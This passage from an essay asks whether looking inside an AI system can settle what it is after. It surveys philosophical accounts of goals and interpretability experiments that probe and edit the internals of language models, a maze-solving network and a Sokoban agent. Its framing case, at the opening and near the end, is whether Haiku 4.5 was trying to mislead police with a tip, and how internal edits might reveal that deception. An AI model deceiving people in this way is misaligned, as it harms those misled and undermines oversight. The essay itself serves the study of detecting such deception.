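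## Can looking inside a system settle what it is after?

Researchers who want to know whether Haiku 4.5 was trying to mislead the police can study the model's internal calculations as well as its behaviour. The company that runs the model can record every number in those calculations. Suppose somebody did this while Haiku 4.5 was writing its tip, and found a pattern that usually appears when the model expects a reader to be deceived. Whether that would show what the tip was for depends on what a purpose is, which philosophers disagree about.

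### Four accounts of what a goal is

Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that reasons are causes. Someone can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose the customer at the coffee machine wants a coffee and would also like to be rid of a heavy coin. If she paid for the sake of the coffee, then on Davidson's view this is true because her desire for coffee caused her to pay. Her goal, on this view, is an inner state with effects, which somebody might find.

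Anscombe saw no need for an inner state that makes behaviour intentional. In a passage that Compagno quotes, she connects the word "intentional" with "a form of description of events", and he adopts her view. In his example, a boulder that rolls past a tree misses it but doesn't *fail* to hit it, because "fail" is a word we use for things that try, and examining the inside of the boulder couldn't show whether it had failed.

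In his 2023 paper, Compagno also draws the causal model that he thinks Davidson would need, with the intention as a variable of its own:

weather → temperature before → intention → heater → temperature after

He points out that one can delete the intention from this chain and lose nothing. That is correct for somebody who only has records of the weather, the heater and the room, but not for somebody who can set the intention from outside. According to the full chain, giving the occupant the intention to warm the room would switch the heater on in any weather. The shortened chain can't represent that experiment because it leaves out the intention. Nobody knows how to perform the experiment on a person, but researchers can at least attempt it on an artificial network because they can overwrite any number inside it.

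For Dennett, a system has a goal if attributing that goal predicts its behaviour well, and there is no further fact to discover. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that, on this view, two different attributions can be equally valid if each predicts successfully in its own context. They also think that people who search for goals inside AI models are closer to Davidson than to Dennett. In *Teleological Realism* (2005), the philosopher Scott Sehon agrees with Anscombe that explanations by ends don't reduce to explanations by causes. But he holds that explanations by ends are true or false whether or not anyone finds them useful, and he would choose between competing ones by asking which makes better sense of what the agent does and would do.

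| Account | "She paid to get a coffee" is false if | What looking inside her could add |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | her desire for coffee didn't cause her to pay | it could show that the desire played no part |
| Anscombe and Compagno | she would have paid with no coffee in prospect | only clues to what she would have done |
| Dennett | another account predicts her behaviour better | better predictions |
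| Sehon | another end makes better sense of her behaviour | clues, but finding no inner state refutes nothing |

In most cases all four would have the investigator run the same experiment with an empty machine. They disagree when an agent has a backup reason. Suppose the customer is thinking only of coffee, but if the machine had been empty she would have remembered the heavy coin and paid anyway to get rid of it. Taking away the coffee doesn't stop her, but taking away both effects does, so the tests on sets of effects would count both as her reasons. Davidson would say that she paid for the coffee alone, and a good enough record of what she was thinking might show that he is right.

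One difficulty for Davidson's own account is that a desire can cause an act in the wrong way. In his example, a climber wants to be free of the weight of another man on his rope, and the thought so unnerves him that he loses his grip. His desire made him let go, but he didn't let go in order to satisfy it. An investigator who shows that a desire caused an act therefore still has to show how it did so.

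### A language model in a grid

Arghal and colleagues tested the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download, and also examined its internals. They gave it a map made of text characters, with one letter for its position and another for the goal, and told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. At each step the model reasoned in writing and then chose to go up, down, left or right. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open rooms to mazes. The model made optimal moves 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest.

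They then reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, flipped it about its diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of these changes made a statistically significant difference. This counts against the idea that the model merely had a favourite direction, since a model that just headed up and to the right would have done worse on the changed grids. Swapping the start and the goal is the same test as the reversed level for the CoinRun agents.

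Keys distracted the model even when it had no use for them. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The 75% figure is weaker evidence of distraction than it seems, because only about 3% of the model's moves were non-optimal, and some of those would have gone towards the key by chance. In another grid, with two equally short routes, the model took the one with a useless key 67.3% of the time.

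Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. If so, it may have had a second goal besides the one in its instructions. But the instructions also explained at length that it had to pick up a key before it could open a door, so it may have fetched the key because it mistakenly believed it would need it. An experimenter could leave out that explanation and see whether the model still fetched the key.

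The researchers used *probes*, small programs that learn to predict some fact from a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it runs. They took activations from just before the model began to reason and just after it finished. One kind of probe predicted what each square of the grid contained. It was right about 70% of the time overall and 75.7% on 11 by 11 grids, where a simpler linear probe was right 39.1% of the time. It correctly labelled the goal's square in 83–99% of cases and the model's own in 72–100%, depending on the size of the grid, but it tended to give neighbouring squares the same labels. Its best estimate of either position was on average less than two steps from the true one.

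| What the probes predicted | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| What a square contains | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Distance to the goal | wrong by 3.2 steps on average | wrong by 2.7 steps on average |
| The model's next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |

After the model had reasoned, its activations revealed less about the map and more about its next move. Longer plans were easier to read before reasoning, when the best probe predicted five moves in a row correctly 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time (0.25⁵), but that baseline is too low because routes often continue in a straight line. If routes kept their direction at 70% of steps, guessing one direction and repeating it would be right 0.25 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 6% of the time, with no knowledge of the model's plans.

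Arghal and colleagues also used the probes to study why the model made mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map recovered by the probes. The researchers infer that many of the mistakes came from an imprecise internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. The reverse comparison weakens this inference, because 61–87% of the moves that were wrong on the recovered map, depending on grid size, were right on the real grid. Overall, about 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the recovered map, so the model apparently had better information than the probes could recover.

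The recovered map did better when the researchers allowed three, five or ten candidate positions for the model and for the goal. But a move is more likely to fit at least one of ten positions than a single position. As with an unrestricted list of goals, a match is weaker evidence when the investigator allows more candidates.

### Reading a state and changing it

Even a perfect probe wouldn't show that a network uses the information the probe detects. Pearl's contrast between seeing and doing applies here too, because an experimenter has to change an inner state to find out whether it guides behaviour.

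Arghal and colleagues tried this by copying activations between two runs in which the model or the goal was in a different place, so that different moves were best. Copying a single layer, one stage of the network's calculation, never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, while copying every layer at once always did. We can learn little about goals from the second result, because overwriting every layer at the point where the model reads the grid is much like giving it a different grid, and doing so just before it answers is much like replacing its answer.

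*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner instead. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between them, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A formula based on three distances correctly predicted its choice in 82.4% of mazes. The network was more likely to go to cheese that was closer in a straight line, even after allowing for walking distance.

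Mini and colleagues found 11 channels about halfway through the network that tracked the position of the cheese. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid of activations. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. They could also often send the network to a chosen part of the maze by raising a single activation out of 32,768, even when the real cheese was elsewhere, though this didn't work for every location. Moving the real cheese steered the network better than any edit did, so the network probably also tracks cheese in ways they didn't find.

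The channels that Mini and colleagues call representations of a goal are better described as representations of where the cheese is. A network that walks to an empty square because somebody has altered its record of the cheese's position is still after cheese, just as a person who follows a false sign to a café is still after coffee. Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with cheese in the maze and without it. Subtracting it made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but often had the same effect as hiding the cheese.

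To change the goal itself, an edit would have to leave the network's record of the cheese intact but make the network head for something else. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner comes closer, as it drew the network further into the corner. But if the vector represented how strongly the network was aiming for the corner, subtracting it should have kept the network away, and it didn't.

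Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, edited the plans of an agent that had learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four marked squares and can't pull them back. The agent was given no model of what its moves would do. Probes could predict from its activations whether it would later step onto each square, from which side, and which way it would push a box off it. Together, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to marked squares, and they became more accurate when the agent had extra time before its first move.

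The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one. In some levels the agent had to walk the route, and in others it had to push a box along it. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. As a control, they added random patterns of similar strength. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route.

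| Layer edited | Walking route: plan edit | Walking route: random edit | Box route: plan edit | Box route: random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns sometimes worked too, perhaps because anything that spoils the short route leaves only the long one, but they worked much less often, especially in the third layer. The edits changed the agent's means but not its end, since it still put every box on a marked square. They also show the kind of causal link that was missing in the climber's case. The agent's plans affect its moves by specifying which moves to make, whereas the climber's desire loosened his grip by unnerving him.

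### Editing language models

Attempts to do the same with language models have had mixed results. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) returned to GPT-OSS-20B with a 9 by 9 grid that contained a key and a door. In three cases they describe, the model chose to move into a wall even though, when asked, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. They asked the question separately, so the model may not have been using that information when it moved.

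The researchers also tried to push the model's activations towards a particular move. It made that move 3.6% of the time, as often as when they pushed in a random direction. Replacing all the activations from the last twelve words or word fragments of its reasoning worked in 20.8% of cases. Changing the reasoning text was far more effective. When they pasted reasoning from one decision into another and made the model answer at once, it gave a probability of 60–67% to the move that went with the pasted text and only 13–17% to its original choice.

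Okcu and colleagues found that inserting a single sentence could change the model's move. When the sentence claimed that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched to that choice if it had assigned its eventual move a probability below 70%, and switched 62.5% of the time if that probability had been at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed its preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

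A model that goes left because someone wrote "left is correct" into its reasoning may still be trying to reach the goal. The sentence could have changed its belief about the route, or the model may have just repeated the sentence. A better test would insert the claim that the goal is on a different square and follow the model for the rest of the run. If the model then navigated around the walls to that square, the edit would have changed its destination and not just one move.

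*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) shows in another setting that the state a probe reads best isn't always the best one to edit. The researchers gave a small Llama model conflicting instructions, such as to answer in the past tense and in the present, and looked for directions in its activations that would change which instruction it followed. The direction that separated the cases most clearly scored only 0.156 on their measure of successful steering, and it made the model refuse or repeat itself. An average of directions they had found for each conflict separately scored 0.530.

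*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that came closer to editing a motive. The researchers pushed several models along an internal direction associated with the incentives in a choice between two actions. This shifted the models' preferences, but "weakly and selectively". The researchers had first removed the part of the direction that merely favoured one answer letter over another, but they acknowledge that what remained may not be purely strategic.

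*Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that switched on the behaviour for 12 tasks in three models by adjusting fewer than 0.1% of their neurons. It often worked as well as showing the model ten examples. This is strong evidence that those neurons help to determine which task a model performs. But a model can perform a task without pursuing an end. To show that the edit had given a model a goal, the researchers would have to put an obstacle in its way and see whether it found another route.

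### One goal, many mechanisms

Rajcic and Søgaard object that different mechanisms can produce the same goal. Two mice may both seek cheese through quite different brain mechanisms, and even a single brain may contain several mechanisms for seeking it. Philosophers call this *multiple realisability*.

Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks that involved separating two clusters of points. They then trained probes to tell from a network's weights, the fixed numbers that training produces, which task it had learned. Once they had enough networks for a reliable result, neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in a network, though they grant that the probes' limitations might explain the failure.

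A network with only two weights shows how such a probe can fail even though the weights contain the information it needs. Suppose the network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and that one task needs the product ab to be positive and the other needs it to be negative. The weights 2 and 3 compute the same function as −2 and −3, while 2 and −3 give the opposite output. If all four combinations of signs are equally common, neither weight alone helps identify the task, and a linear probe will do no better than chance. The sign of the product always identifies the task. Larger networks can have far more equivalent sets of weights, so even a non-linear probe might not learn the rule from 1,000 examples.

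The same dividing line may have solved both tasks. In that case, some of the networks may have been doing exactly the same thing and differed only in how they were trained. If the networks behaved differently, the quickest way to find out which task one had learned would be to give it a few points to sort.

The experiment doesn't generalise far. Arghal and colleagues trained their probes on a single network and read its activations while it was working, so they didn't need two networks to store the same thing in the same way. A program that sorts points also has no surroundings to act on, so it can't pursue anything in the sense that a mouse pursues cheese.

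Multiple realisability does limit what a failed search can prove. Failing to find one mouse's mechanism in another mouse is no evidence that the second mouse has no interest in cheese. Even within one network, blocking a single mechanism may change nothing if others can take over, as they could in the maze network. Suppose Anthropic suppressed whatever Haiku 4.5 uses to represent what a reader will believe. If the model then stopped writing false tips but still filled in other forms, that would support the claim that it had been trying to deceive. If it kept writing them, the researchers might have missed another representation of what the reader will believe.

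A goal may also depend on things outside the agent. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that searches for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. They argue that if all the yellow things around it are cheese, cheese can be its goal even if nothing inside the mouse represents cheese. If an experimenter offered the mouse a yellow ball and some white cheese, and it chose the ball, then "something yellow" was the better description of its goal all along.

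Their other example is an astronaut on her way to the Evening Star, which is the planet Venus. As with the jar of seven biscuits, no experiment can separate going to the Evening Star from going to Venus, but an astronaut who didn't know they were the same planet might turn back if she heard her destination called Venus.

Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, who found brain cells in mice that track the animal's progress towards a goal. They suggest that a mouse can pursue a goal without representing it, so searching for such a representation may fail. But a measure of progress still provides some evidence of the goal, since it should be highest where the mouse is trying to go. If researchers moved the reward and the cells' activity shifted to match the new route, that would be good evidence of where the mouse was now heading.

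### Two brains that do equally well

Larissa Albantakis thinks that looking inside a system can show whether it is an agent at all, which is a more basic question than what its goal is. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes simulated creatures that evolved to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Each had a brain of at most eight elements, which could only be on or off. After 60,000 generations, 13 of 50 separate populations had produced creatures that never made a mistake.

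In some of these brains, signals ran only from the sensors towards the motors, but in six of the 13, some elements also fed signals back to one another. Albantakis applies *integrated information theory*, best known as a theory of consciousness, which measures how much the parts of a system constrain one another. On this theory, a brain without feedback scores zero and is only a cascade of switches with no boundary of its own, while one with feedback contains a core that counts as a single entity, separate from its surroundings. Since both kinds of creature catch the blocks equally well, she concludes that we can't infer agency from apparently goal-directed behaviour. She also thinks that even the creatures with integrated brains are far from having goals of their own.

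She is right that equal success at a task doesn't prove that two creatures work the same way inside. She also warns that a brain may not use the information that someone can decode from it, and the experiments on language models support this. But her conclusion about agency assumes that integration is what makes something an agent, and watching the creatures can't test that assumption. She acknowledges that a brain without feedback could in principle perform any task, given enough elements and time.

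Integration has consequences that an experimenter can check. When Albantakis and her colleagues gave the creatures a harder task, with four sizes of block to tell apart, more integrated brains evolved. Her explanation is that feedback lets a small brain do what would otherwise take a larger one. If brains without feedback evolved just as readily when elements were scarce, that would refute this explanation, but not her claim that brains without feedback have no goals.
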